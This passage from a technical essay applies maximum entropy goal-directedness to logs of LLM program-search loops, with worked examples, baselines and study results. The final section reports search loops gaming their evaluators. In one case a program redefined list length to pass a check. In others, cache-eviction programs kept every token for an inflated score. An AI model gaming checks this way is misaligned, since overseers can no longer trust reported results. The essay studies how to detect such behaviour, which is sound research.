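The invariance doesn't extend to nonlinear transformations. Squaring the constructed gains makes them 1, 4, 0 and 0 and lowers MEG to 0.180. "More points" and "more ones" in the work on Zarankiewicz numbers would also have different MEG values, because the bonus for matching or beating the record is not a fixed multiplier. The invariance also fails if the observer rescales only part of a log. Gains usually shrink during a run, and a model with a single β fitted to choices between gains of 0.1 will predict practically random choices between later gains of 0.001, even if the proposer picks the best edit every time. Fitting early and late proposals separately would reveal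 this, but would require a second parameter.

The measure is proved to lie between zero and the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options. Random choice gives zero. The measure reaches the upper limit if the system always takes the only optimal option, which in the constructed log means changing the algorithm 200 times out of 200. The sum grows with the number of decisions, so a long log will have a higher total than a short one from the same proposer, and a value per proposal is easier to compare.

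MEG is also zero for any utility function that the decisions cannot affect. All policies then attain the same average utility, so the most random policy that attains it is uniform choice, which predicts the decisions no better than the uniform baseline. For example, MEG is exactly zero for the hypothesis that the proposer aims for high-scoring parents, because the selector picks the parent before the proposer writes anything. This is true even if edit types and parent scores are strongly correlated in the log.

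The same reasoning applies to a flat evaluator. If a problem is so hard that every edit type has an expected gain of zero, MEG with respect to the score is zero whatever the proposer does, whether it renames variables 200 times in a row or works through a sensible list of algorithms. A zero in such a run is therefore not evidence that the proposer is indifferent to the score.

### Why the older model depends on units

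The older maximum causal entropy method is meant to recover a goal. The observer chooses features, such as code length and running time, and the method finds the most random policy whose feature averages match those of the observed behavior. According to Gleave and Toyer, the weights that enforce the match can be read, with some reservations, as the weights of a reward function. The slope of the objective used to fit them is again the difference between observed and modeled averages, and the result is the same as a maximum-likelihood fit.

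This reward function is a weighted sum of features. Practitioners who want a nonlinear one, such as a neural network, put it directly into the exponential formula. Gleave and Toyer note that this works well in practice but no longer has the maximum-entropy justification. MacDermott and colleagues keep the justification by constraining only the average utility and considering every value that average could take.

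Putting a known utility function directly into the exponential formula fixes β at 1, so the system's predicted competence depends on the units of utility. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the forecast scores −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with ±2, so changing the units makes the mouse look more goal-directed. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the scores are −0.53 and −0.82. A coin flip scores −0.69, so doubling the utilities makes a useful forecast worse than chance.

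This problem affects search logs more than the mouse, because evaluators report everything from fractions to thousands of points. With β fixed at 1, the model gains 0.192 nats over uniform choice on the constructed log. If the evaluator reported one-tenth of each score, the gain would be 0.052 nats. If it reported ten times each score, the gain would be −5.6 nats, because the model would assign nearly all the probability to an algorithm change and very little to half of the logged proposals.

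### Maximizers and minimizers

Scale invariance also holds for negative multipliers, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also has a MEG of 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues defend this because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a level of performance is an accident, and consistently bad performance is also unlikely to be an accident. For those who prefer to call such behavior negatively goal-directed, they offer a correction that multiplies MEG by the sign of the observed average utility minus the average under uniform choice.

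The constructed proposer averages 1.3 points against 0.75, so its corrected value is +0.210. A proposer that tuned constants and changed algorithms 10% of the time each, and tidied and renamed 40% of the time each, would average 0.3 points, with a fitted β of −0.86 and a MEG of 0.172. That MEG would make it appear almost as strongly directed towards the score as the first proposer, but the correction changes its value to −0.172.

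Maximizing and minimizing are fully symmetric only if there is a single worst option. The constructed log has two worst options, since tidying and renaming both gain nothing. A proposer that always renamed would reach only 0.693, half the ceiling, because no preference about the score could explain why it renames instead of tidying.

Any report on a search log should include the correction, if only to catch clerical errors. Some evaluators return an error to be minimized, and others return the same error with a minus sign. An observer who confuses the two will get the same uncorrected MEG as one who has the sign right.

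### What a log leaves out

MacDermott and colleagues state that nobody can compute MEG from observational data alone. The formula needs the expected utility of every option, including the ones the system passed over, so computing MEG requires the ability to run other policies in the same environment and measure the outcomes. It doesn't require an explicit causal model.

The calculation for the constructed log avoided this by treating every prompt as the same situation. It assumed that an algorithm change would have gained 2 points on average at the 100 prompts where the proposer did something else. The log contains no evidence for that assumption. If the current algorithm was already good at those 100 prompts, and replacing it would have lost 3 points, then the proposer changed the algorithm exactly when doing so gained points. The table of frequencies and mean gains is unchanged, but the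 fitted β is about 1.98 and MEG is 0.787. If an algorithm change would instead have gained 5 points at those prompts, then the proposer missed its best opportunities 100 times, and MEG is 0.006. The same 200 logged proposals are therefore compatible with a proposer that follows the score closely and with one that practically ignores it.

Identifying an unknown goal requires even more. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the assumptions under which behavioral experiments can identify one in principle. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design new environments for the agent, and the agent must maximize its utility perfectly and generalize perfectly. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. MEG with a known utility function is less demanding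 because the observer supplies the goal and the model allows for mistakes, but it still requires trying out other choices.

Program-search loops make it unusually easy to score programs that the search never produced, because the evaluator is code. The user typically provides the evaluator in AlphaEvolve, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), so whoever runs the search can also run the evaluator on other programs. Pelleriti and colleagues excluded from their collection every run that they could not rerun against its original evaluator. The observer can take a logged prompt, ask a model for an edit of each type that the proposer did not choose, and score the results.

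Replies to the same prompt vary, so estimating the average gain for each type of edit takes several programs. In one circle-packing case that Pelleriti and colleagues replayed, only half of the ten programs passed evaluation. The observer must also decide what value to assign a failed program, because this affects the expected gain of an edit that fails half the time. Asking for a particular type of edit may also change its quality, since a model might replace an algorithm less well when told to than when it does so without being asked.

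### What re-evaluation costs

The constructed log would need 3,000 more programs to include five for each of the three unchosen types at all 200 prompts. At two minutes per evaluation, that would take 100 hours on one machine. A random sample of 20 prompts would need 300 programs and ten hours, so it is a sensible place to start.

Model fees are often the smaller concern. Peng and colleagues report that the average model cost of a complete AgenticEvolve run was at most $4.50 for every combination of model and task. But output length varies greatly between models. In their OpenEvolve runs, DeepSeek produced an average of 15,000 to 27,000 output tokens per request, compared with 2,500 to 4,800 for GLM. The 3,000 extra programs would therefore take 45 to 81 million output tokens with DeepSeek and 7.5 to 14.4 million with GLM.

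Evaluation takes much more time and computation when the evolving program is itself an AI agent. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that repeating one such search takes about 800 task evaluations, each with a time limit of an hour. Each evaluation can involve many model calls and a round of software tests. Most observers of such a run could not evaluate fifteen extra programs per prompt.

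All these estimates are for single choices. Soft value iteration also requires the value of every situation an edit could lead to, and a proposer's situation depends on the whole archive. Gleave and Toyer explain that without the backward recursion, one would have to list exponentially many histories. The recursion saves work when different histories lead to the same situation, which happens constantly in a small gridworld. In program search this almost never happens, because two edits of the same type yield different programs, and each program changes what the selector can put into later prompts. With four edit types, there are about a million possible sequences over the next ten turns, before counting the different programs within each type.

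MacDermott and colleagues expect that MEG may well be intractable in large problems, and suggest estimating the values by random sampling when they can't be calculated exactly. For a search log, this would mean continuing the run from each alternative program for a few turns and recording the best score. Ten more turns from each of the 3,000 programs would add 30,000 proposals. These continuations would follow the real proposer's choices, whereas soft value iteration requires those of a model proposer at the same β. Sampling is practical for a handful of prompts at most, to check whether edits that looked like mistakes led to better scores later.

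## Choosing the baseline of goal-free behavior

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Random choice is a plausible explanation for a mouse going left or right, but not for the edits a language model proposes. Even when nobody scores the results, a model is unlikely to rename variables exactly as often as it changes algorithms. If the edits it favors also tend to raise the score, MEG counts that preference as evidence that the model is pursuing the score.

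The constructed log shows how large this error can be. Suppose the observer removes all scores from the same 200 prompts and sends them to the same model, which then tunes constants in 40% of its replies, changes the algorithm in 30%, tidies in 20% and renames in 10%. The model cannot be responding to scores it never saw, but at the mean gains from the log, its edits would improve the score by 1.0 point on average, compared with 0.75 for uniform choice. The fit therefore returns a β of 0.35 and a MEG of 0.044 nats. Over 200 proposals the total is 8.8 nats, which makes the replies more than 6,000 times as probable under the score hypothesis as under uniform choice.

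### Three possible baselines

Uniform choice is easy to compute because the observer only needs the number of options. It removes what a proposer would gain by picking edit types at random. But it depends on how the observer divides the options, which is why splitting "tune constants" in two made the constructed proposer seem to avoid tuning. A baseline sampled from a model mostly avoids this problem. If half of the tuning edits raise a constant in both the log and the baseline, splitting the type gives each new type half the original share in both, so the comparison doesn't change.

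The score-blind proposer gets the same prompts, including the parent program, the problem statement and any instructions, but without the scores. The shared inputs affect both the log and the baseline, so their effects largely cancel out. The selector's influence also largely cancels out, because both versions of the model work from parents that the selector picked by score. The remaining difference between the log and the baseline is mainly the effect of showing the model the scores.

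Removing the scores takes some care, because other information can also reveal how well a program did. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, include a no-feedback condition in their experiments on prompt and program optimizers. They blank out the overall score, omit the results for individual test cases and replace the feedback with "(no feedback)". In Discovery Loop, the observer would have to remove the scoreboard, the outcomes in the list of past ideas and any label that marks a program as the champion. In FunSearch, only the order of the two programs reveals which is better, so a score-blind version would shuffle them. More detailed feedback leaves more to remove. For example, *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) proposes turning each evaluation into a set of records about the program's components.

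A score-blind baseline requires one extra model request per logged prompt. The observer can classify the replies without running the evaluator, although evaluating a sample would show whether the model's algorithm changes get worse when it can't see the scores. Sander paid $27.72 for 14 requests, or about $2 each, so 200 more would cost about $400. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) got 25 to 40 ShinkaEvolve proposals per dollar in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. At that rate, 200 requests would cost $5 to $8.

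For the third baseline, the observer samples repeatedly and independently from the run's first prompt. Comparing the log with these samples removes whatever the model can do on the problem unaided. But the log differs from the samples in its parent programs and history as well as its scores, so the observer can't attribute the difference to the scores. Edit types can also change in meaning, because late in a run the proposer is editing a program that has already been improved many times, while the independent samples still start from the seed program or from nothing.

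For these reasons, independent sampling is better suited to comparing final results than to predicting edits. Comparing results requires evaluating every sample, but the samples can run in parallel. Gideoni and colleagues tested two sampling methods, which took one to three hours per mathematical problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten hours.

The samples for any model baseline should come in the same format as the logged proposals. In a test on one mathematical inequality, Yang and colleagues compared TurboEvolve runs, which ask for several programs in a single request, with runs that replaced each such request with a group of one-program requests. After about 798 programs, the runs with joint requests had reached an average bound of 0.3306 and those with separate requests 0.3474, where lower is better. The format alone can therefore affect a search, and an observer who compared a log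 in one format with a baseline in the other could mistake the effect of the format for an effect of the scores.

### Weighting the baseline by the score

The model policies behind MEG start from uniform choice at β = 0 and favor better options more strongly as β rises. The adapted measure starts from the baseline instead. If q(d | s) is the baseline probability of option d at prompt s, and u(d, s) is the option's expected utility, the model policy is

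```
π_β(d | s) = q(d | s) × exp(β × u(d, s)) / Z(β, s)
Z(β, s)    = sum over options d' of q(d' | s) × exp(β × u(d', s))
```

and the gain over the baseline is

```
G = max over β of the average of [ ln π_β(d | s) − ln q(d | s) ]
  = max over β of [ β × ū − average of ln Z(β, s) ]
```

The averages run over the logged proposals, and ū is the observed mean utility. As before, the best fit is where the model's mean utility equals ū. With a uniform q, G is identical to MEG for single choices. With any other q, β = 0 means that the proposer follows its habits.

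G cannot be negative because it is the maximum gain over β, and the gain is zero at β = 0, where the model policy is the baseline.

There is also an upper limit, the relative entropy between the behavior and the baseline. For a single prompt it is

```
KL(π ‖ q) = sum over options d of π(d) × ln( π(d) / q(d) )
```

This quantity, also called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average gain of an observer who knows the proposer's policy exactly. It is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. For any β,

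```
average of ln( π_β / q ) = KL(π ‖ q) − KL(π ‖ π_β)
```

The last term is never negative, so G cannot exceed KL(π ‖ q). G equals this upper bound only if the behavior is the baseline weighted by some exponential of the utility, or the limit of such policies as β grows. With several prompts, the upper bound is the average of KL(π ‖ q) over the prompts.

The exponential weighting has the same kind of justification as in MEG. Among all policies with a given average utility, π_β has the smallest relative entropy from the baseline, so it departs from the baseline only as much as that average requires. If the baseline is uniform, minimizing relative entropy is the same as maximizing entropy.

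The measure adapts MEG, in which MacDermott and colleagues subtract only the uniform guess. The idea of staying close to a baseline is older than MEG. Relative-entropy inverse reinforcement learning seeks the policy closest to a baseline among those that match the observed feature averages. KL-regularized control uses the same mathematics to design a system. The designer rewards the system for utility, minus a penalty of λ times the relative entropy between its policy and a default policy. For a single choice, the best policy is then the default weighted by exp(utility / λ), which is π_β with β = 1/λ.

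### The constructed log again

With the score-blind shares as the baseline, the fitted β is about 0.518.

| Edit type | Mean score gain | Score-blind share | Logged share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune constants | 1 | 40% | 30% | 37.0% |
| Change algorithm | 2 | 30% | 50% | 46.5% |
| Tidy code | 0 | 20% | 10% | 11.0% |
| Rename | 0 | 10% | 10% | 5.5% |

Z is 1.816, so the gain is 0.518 × 1.3 − ln 1.816, or about 0.076 nats per proposal. The ceiling is 0.100, so the score accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the log and the model's habits. It predicts the drop in tidying well but also predicts a drop in renaming that did not happen. No preference about the score could explain why tidying dropped and renaming did not, because neither edit raises the score.

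The gain against uniform choice was 0.210 nats, so about 64% of it has disappeared. Habit explains a smaller share of the proposer's advantage in points. The score-blind model covers 0.25 of the 0.55 points between uniform choice and the log, or 45%. The gain in nats shrinks faster because it grows roughly with the square of the difference in mean utility.

Changing the baseline can also raise the result. If the score-blind model had tuned constants 20% of the time, changed algorithms 10%, tidied 30% and renamed 40%, the gain would be 0.67 nats, more than three times the value against uniform choice. The sign correction must also use the new baseline. A proposer that averages 0.9 points does better than uniform choice but worse than the original score-blind model, so its corrected value against that model is negative.

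A gain of 0.076 nats per proposal comes to about 15 nats over the whole log, but this treats the score-blind shares as exact when they are estimates. The log averages 0.3 points more than the baseline. If the mean gain of each edit type is treated as known, the standard error of that difference is about 0.08 with 200 score-blind replies. With 20 replies it is 0.18, too large to rule out chance. A proposer that ignored the scores would also show an average gain of about 0.005 nats with 200 replies and 0.028 with 20. Small samples can miss an edit type, which sets its baseline probability to zero and makes the ceiling infinite if the type appears in the log. Adding a small count to every type avoids this.

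### How loops compare with plain sampling

Several studies from 2026 compare program-search loops with simpler sampling at equal budgets. They report final results, so none yields a value of G, but they give some idea of how much the scores matter.

Gideoni and colleagues make the broadest comparison, using two baselines. The first draws programs independently from one prompt and keeps the best. The second, sequential conditioned sampling, works in generations. It picks three programs at random from those that ran successfully in the previous generation and adds them to the prompt with their scores. Neither baseline selects programs by score during the search.

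On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 per method on each problem, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling did so on six. When packing 26 circles, independent sampling reached a sum of radii of 2.632, sequential sampling 2.63590 and ShinkaEvolve 2.63598. On ten programming tasks that call for heuristics for hard optimization problems, each method wrote 50 programs per task, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, and independent sampling did so in two.

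The baselines did surprisingly well, though the mathematical comparison rests on a single ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The results suggest that on many of these problems a model can reach a good score without using earlier scores. They don't show that ShinkaEvolve's proposer ignored the scores it saw, since a proposer can respond to feedback and gain little from it. Sequential sampling comes close to testing whether a proposer uses scores, because scores influence its search only through the prompt. Rerunning it with the scores deleted would be fairly cheap, at $20 per problem.

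In other studies the loop scores higher than independent sampling. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) had a model write controllers that divide radio capacity among mobile services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. On a scale where a simple threshold rule scores 0% and a policy with perfect knowledge of the radio channel scores 100%, independent prompting averaged 16.3% on unseen data and evolution from scratch averaged 32.1%. The runs varied so much that this difference is only about twice its standard error. For chip placement, *CoEvoP&R* (2026) reports a score of 2.14 for one-shot sampling and 3.42 for evolution with scores as the only feedback. Both used 24 of the most compute-intensive evaluations, but evolution took 29 GPU-hours and sampling took 16.

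If the loop outscores independent edits of the seed program, that is weak evidence that the proposer uses the scores, because selection alone can produce the advantage. The coin-flipping proposer ignores the scores in both cases, but it gained about 100 points in a loop and would never gain more than one point from 200 independent edits of the seed.

Yang and Shi measured how much inheritance contributes when the model sees feedback with or without it. In 1,750 runs on nine tasks, each proposal edited either the original program or prompt, or the best one so far. Editing the best one raised accuracy by an average of 0.238 on the seven main tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy was also 0.157 higher when the model saw four failures of the best version than when it saw a summary of all the original's failures. Most of the tasks require the model to discover hidden rules one after another,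 which favors inheritance, and editing a better version also changes which failures the model sees. Still, much of what a loop gains over sampling could come from inheritance.

The code in the prompt can also supply information unrelated to its score. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari raised evolution's result from 32.1% to 51.0% by starting it from the simple threshold rule, which scores 0% by definition. The rule's code contained a formula for radio efficiency that was not in the task prompt.

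The closest published experiment to a score-blind proposer is in *PINNForge* (2026), which evolves neural networks that solve equations from physics. One variant hid from the model all results of running the programs but kept building on earlier programs. Its median error on 12 equations was 12.1 times that of the full system. Replacing evolution with independent generation, at the same number of evaluations, raised the error 10.1-fold. The model therefore seems to make good use of feedback in this system. But the variant hid detailed diagnostics as well as scores, and it also lost the system's memory of earlier results. In one example, the diagnostics located a persistent error near a shock wave, which a score alone could not have done, and the next program sampled more points in such places.

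*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) likewise finds that programs stay relatively poor without evaluation feedback, and that evaluating each program on a random subset of the tests works almost as well as using all of them. But a search without evaluations has no scores to select by, so the lack of selection may explain the poor programs as much as the proposer's lack of scores does.

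All these comparisons may depend on the budget. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks with many combinations of restarts and iterations. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting program was the best with forty.

### Habits that carry a goal

The main objection to the score-blind baseline is that it may subtract goal-directed behavior that the model learned in training. A model rewarded for making programs faster and more accurate would learn to prefer new algorithms to new variable names, and would keep that preference when it could not see scores. Similarly, an engineer who makes useful changes without seeing the benchmark results is still trying to improve the program, and an observer who subtracted those changes would miss most of the engineer's purpose.

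The problem statement strengthens the objection, because a score-blind prompt for circle packing still includes the goal of maximizing the sum of radii. A capable model can use that goal to predict which edits are likely to help. The better its predictions, the less it needs the scores, and the smaller the gain over the baseline. A strongly goal-directed proposer can therefore have a low G.

I think the objection is right about what the baseline removes, but it doesn't justify going back to uniform choice. A model might change algorithms often because its training rewarded better programs, or because the code it learned from contains many such changes. Either cause would produce the same frequencies and the same MEG of 0.044 for the score-blind replies. Changing the evaluator or shuffling the scores would show more directly what the proposer responds to.

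Other baselines can separate some of these influences. Removing both the objective and the scores from the prompt would show how much the model relies on the stated task. The pretrained model, if available, can serve as a baseline for measuring the effects of later training. Developers often fine-tune language models with a KL penalty, and in the ideal case the fine-tuned model's habits are those of the pretrained model weighted by an exponential of the training reward. Comparing the two models would then measure how much the fine-tuned model pursues that reward. However, the pretrained model may follow the prompt too poorly for the edit types to be comparable.

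Some loops train the proposer during the search. *From Search to Signal* (2026), for example, uses evaluation results as training feedback for the model that writes the programs. By the end of such a run, this training has changed which programs the model tends to propose, so deleting the scores from the prompt no longer removes their influence. The observer should therefore take the baseline from the model as it was before the run.

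## Looking for goals other than the evaluator's score

The gain of 0.076 nats over the score-blind proposer concerns only one utility function, the evaluator's score. A proposer with no gain on that function could still be pursuing another goal, such as writing short programs or exploiting a loophole in the evaluator. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to cases in which the observer doesn't know what the goal might be. Their example is a content recommender that someone suspects of trying to influence users' preferences, though they don't have a clear idea how.

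### Searching over utility functions

The extended measure is the highest MEG of any utility function in a class:

```
MEG_class(π) = max over U in the class of MEG_U(π)
```

The class can be a short list of hypotheses, or it can contain every possible utility function of some chosen outcomes, which MacDermott and colleagues call target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three functions matter: the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it or is indifferent. Other functions only rescale these, and rescaling a utility function doesn't change its MEG.

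The target variables must include something that the decisions affect, or MEG is zero, but they can also include things the decisions don't affect, such as an instruction. Suppose some prompts ask for shorter code and others for faster code, and the proposer follows them. Its edits may look aimless if the target variables are only length and speed. Adding the instruction to the target variables means the class contains the utility function "short when asked for short, fast when asked for fast", which predicts the edits well.

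In the constructed log, the target could be the score gain, with each edit type's mean gain as its outcome. The observer may then assign any utilities to gains of 0, 1 and 2 points. The best assignment reproduces the logged shares exactly and raises MEG from 0.210 to 0.218. The first point is worth 1.10 and the second 0.51, as if the proposer cared less about each further point. With the score-blind baseline, the measure rises from 0.076 to 0.088, and the first point is worth 0.12 and the second 0.80. The same 200 proposals therefore suggest diminishing returns with one baseline and increasing returns with the other. A fitted utility function describes how the behavior departs from the baseline, so reporting the function without the baseline is misleading.

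Adding functions to the class can never lower the maximum, and part of any increase is due to chance. Each extra freely fitted value adds about 0.0025 nats on average, as fitting β did, so the rise from 0.210 to 0.218 is only about three times what chance would add. If the class is large enough to include functions that reward the exact text of each proposal, it can fit any log, so the observer needs a rule to exclude such goals.

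For large classes, MacDermott and colleagues use a numerical search, their Algorithm 2. The utility function U_θ is typically a neural network with adjustable weights θ:

```
start with some θ, some β and a step size α
repeat until a stopping condition is met:
    compute the model policy for U_θ and β by soft value iteration
    g_β = observed mean of U_θ − its mean under the model policy
    g_θ = observed mean of ∇U_θ − its mean under the model policy
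    β = β + α × g_β
    θ = θ + α × g_θ
return the average log-probability under the model policy − that under uniform choice
```

Here ∇U_θ is the rate at which an outcome's utility changes with each weight. The step for β is the same as in the algorithm for a known utility. The step for θ raises the utility of outcomes that the system reaches more often than the model predicts and lowers the utility of those it reaches less often. For example, if the proposer writes short programs more often than the model predicts, the step raises the utility of short programs.

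The fit has a single peak in β when the utility is known, but it can have many peaks in θ when a neural network represents the utility, and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest. Algorithm 2 therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum MEG over the class, because the value it finds is still the MEG of some utility function in that class. The bound is approximate if the observer estimates the expected utilities by sampling. Running the search from several random starting points and keeping the highest value can tighten the bound.

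### Two experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up, toward the cliff. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown utility, they used a network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a utility to each state.

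The first experiment varied how often the agent moved at random instead of taking its best move.

| Random moves | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both values fall almost to zero, as they should, because a nearly random agent isn't predictable from any utility function over states. The known value is already surprisingly low at 10%. In the second experiment, agents that always took the best move had known values of 16.8 to 37.8. A likely reason is that the model policy gives lower probability to mistakes that lose more utility, whereas this agent makes large and small mistakes equally often, even beside the cliff. Similarly, if a tenth of the proposals in a search log are broken for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a formatting error, and the evaluator penalizes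 them heavily, MEG could be low for a proposer that otherwise follows the score closely.

In the second experiment the agents were all optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four, which made the task easier.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

More policies do well on an easier task, so doing well on it is weaker evidence of a goal, and the known value falls by about half. The unknown value hardly changes, which MacDermott and colleagues explain by the agent's route. Even when there are four goal squares, the agent heads for the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its moves as well as the real reward does. Few policies do well on this narrower goal, so it is the better-supported hypothesis, even though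 nobody gave the agent that goal.

The known value rises again at four squares, from 16.8 to 18.9. The explanation doesn't account for this rise, and MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss it. At one square the unknown value is below the known one. This would be impossible if the unknown value were an exact maximum over all functions of the state, because the environment's reward is one of those functions. The true maximum must be at least 37.8, and the search fell short of it by at least 3.5 nats on average, so the lower bound can be far below the true maximum even on a grid of 40 squares.

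The narrower-goal effect is likely in program search because scores are often totals. In Discovery Loop, for example, the score is a sum over twelve packing problems. If a proposer worked only on the few problems with the most room for improvement, their combined score could predict its edits better than the full score. An observer might conclude that the proposer's goal was to improve only those problems, when working on them was just the easiest way to raise the full score.

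### Goals on the way to the score

A theorem from the same paper explains why intermediate results so often look like goals. Let D be the decisions, T a final outcome and S some results that come in between. If S contains everything about D that matters for T, so that D and T are independent once S is known, then

```
MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)
```

where each side allows every utility function of its variables. MacDermott and colleagues call the intermediate results pseudo-terminal goals, because they look at least as much like the system's final goal as the real one does.

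The proof turns any utility function of the final outcome into one of the intermediate results:

```
U_S(s) = sum over outcomes t of P(t | s) × U_T(t)
```

The utility U_S of an intermediate result s is the average utility U_T of the results t that follow from it. The probabilities P(t | s) don't depend on the policy, because S already contains everything about the decisions that is relevant to T. U_S and U_T therefore have the same average under every policy, so the same policy is the most random one that attains a given average of either utility. Every model policy available for T is thus also available for S, and the maximum for S is at least as high as the maximum for T.

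In program search, S could be the results of individual tests and T the score computed from them. The proposer's MEG is then at least as high for the test results as for the score. Suppose one edit makes test A pass, another makes test B pass, and each adds one point to the score. A proposer that picks the first edit 90% of the time has a MEG of 0.37 nats for the test results but zero for the score, because both edits score the same. The theorem also holds for the gain over a score-blind baseline, because the proof depends only on average utilities.

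It is hard to tell whether the proposer's final goal is to pass particular tests or only to raise the score, because MEG is guaranteed to be higher for the test results in both cases. Separating the two takes an experiment that changes how the tests count toward the score.

When the condition on S fails, the failure can reveal other influences on the score. If the evaluator also deducts points for long programs, the edits affect the score through program length as well, so S has to include it. A program that tampers with the evaluator can also raise its score without changing its true test results. To check for such influences, the observer can recompute the test results independently. If MEG is higher for the score than for those results, something other than the tests is influencing the score. This check requires exact values or very good fits, because a loose lower bound for the test results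 could produce the same gap.

### Candidate goals for a search log

With only 200 proposals, a short list of hypotheses is safer than a neural network. The table gives six candidate goals, the outcome to record for each, and another possible cause of the same pattern.

| Candidate goal | Outcome to record | What could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The evaluator's result | Habits from training |
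| Held-out performance | Result on cases the search never uses | The score, if gains carry over |
| Speed | Time for a fixed amount of work | A time limit in the evaluator |
| Brevity | Change in code length | Advice to simplify |
| Novelty | Distance from earlier programs | An instruction to be original |
| Exploiting a flaw | Broken rules, or score minus an independent recomputation | Accidental bugs |

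As possible goals of the loop, held-out performance and the evaluator's score can be nearly impossible to tell apart. *Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025) tested evolved programs on the validation cases that guided the search, on perturbed versions of those cases and on separate test cases. In bin packing with a Llama model, as FunSearch went from 9,600 to 22,400 programs, its result improved from 4.44 to 3.61 on the validation cases and from 4.21 to 3.45 on the test cases (lower is better). If nearly all improvements carry over like this, a utility function based on either measure ranks the edits in nearly the same order.

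Total running time is a poor measure of speed in some loops. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a mode in which AlphaEvolve evolves search programs, each with a fixed time to find the best construction it can. Every program can use all of its time, so constructions tried per second is a better measure of speed. A faster program has more chances to find a good construction, so speed will usually be correlated with the score.

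Length and novelty are often logged already, because archives such as OpenEvolve's sort programs by them. In the OpenEvolve runs of *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, the prompt also contained three to five archived programs with high scores or unusual code. These programs may have influenced how novel the next one was. The score-blind baseline would largely remove this effect.

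We can test for brevity on the constructed log if we also assume that tidying shortens a program by ten lines and the other edits don't change its length. The proposer tidies 10% of the time. Against uniform choice, MEG for brevity is 0.072 nats, but the corrected value is negative because the proposer tidies less often than it would by choosing uniformly. Against the score-blind baseline, which tidies 20% of the time, the corrected value is −0.037, so showing the model the scores made it less likely to shorten programs.

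### When a search exploits its evaluator

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed eleven mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and reports that runs frequently failed by exploiting flaws in the evaluator. In one participant's run, a program passed a length check without meeting the requirement by creating a new kind of list with an altered definition of length. The setup included an automatic critic that looked for known loopholes in advance, but new ones still appeared during the runs. To detect the altered list, the observer would save the program's raw output, measure it in a separate process and record the difference from the reported score.

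The OpenEvolve runs on cache eviction show why held-out performance is not enough. Each program had to compress the cache that a language model builds up as it reads a long text, by choosing a limited number of tokens to keep. The evaluator measured how well the model then did on long-text tasks. Two of four runs reported a score of 95.6, the same as without compression. Both programs had lost the few characters of code that cut the list of tokens to the permitted length, so they kept every token, and the evaluator didn't check how many were kept. After the researchers repaired them, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 at 88% compression. The best rule in the paper scored 84.6.

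The same flaw came up in a later run of 1,500 turns. At turn 1,073, the best program scored 90.7 by legitimate means. By turn 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 by again retaining every token had replaced it. This time the missing characters were in a part of the file that the comments marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce the marking and its default prompt didn't mention it. The 95.6 came from the held-out stage of the evaluation, which didn't expose the flaw because retaining every token works on any text. Only a count of the retained tokens would have revealed the problem.

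The proposer probably wasn't aiming for this. The model was fairly small and ran without step-by-step reasoning during the long run, and dropping a few characters is an ordinary mistake. One such mistake in more than a thousand turns is enough, because the archive keeps it. To test whether a proposer pursues a flaw, the observer should count only new exploits, excluding programs that inherited one, and compare the rate with the score-blind proposer's.

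Suppose that in some other log of 200 proposals, 5% contain a new exploit, compared with 1% of the score-blind replies. The gain is

```
0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.041 nats
```

per proposal, or about 8 nats in total. Against a uniform choice between exploiting and not exploiting, the corrected value would be −0.49, and the proposer would appear to avoid exploits. The score-blind rate needs a large sample, however, since 200 replies would contain only about two exploits.

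An exploit also changes the rest of the log. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a single program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection and spread through the population. For example, an exponential selector at a temperature of 1 would choose a program scoring 95.6 over one scoring 90.7 in 99% of draws. In the paper's system, Vesper, a separate agent reads the code of each program that passes evaluation. If the agent judges that a program exploits the evaluator, Vesper stops using it as a parent. Those judgments would be a convenient exploitation variable for the log if the rejected programs stay in it and someone checks a sample by hand.

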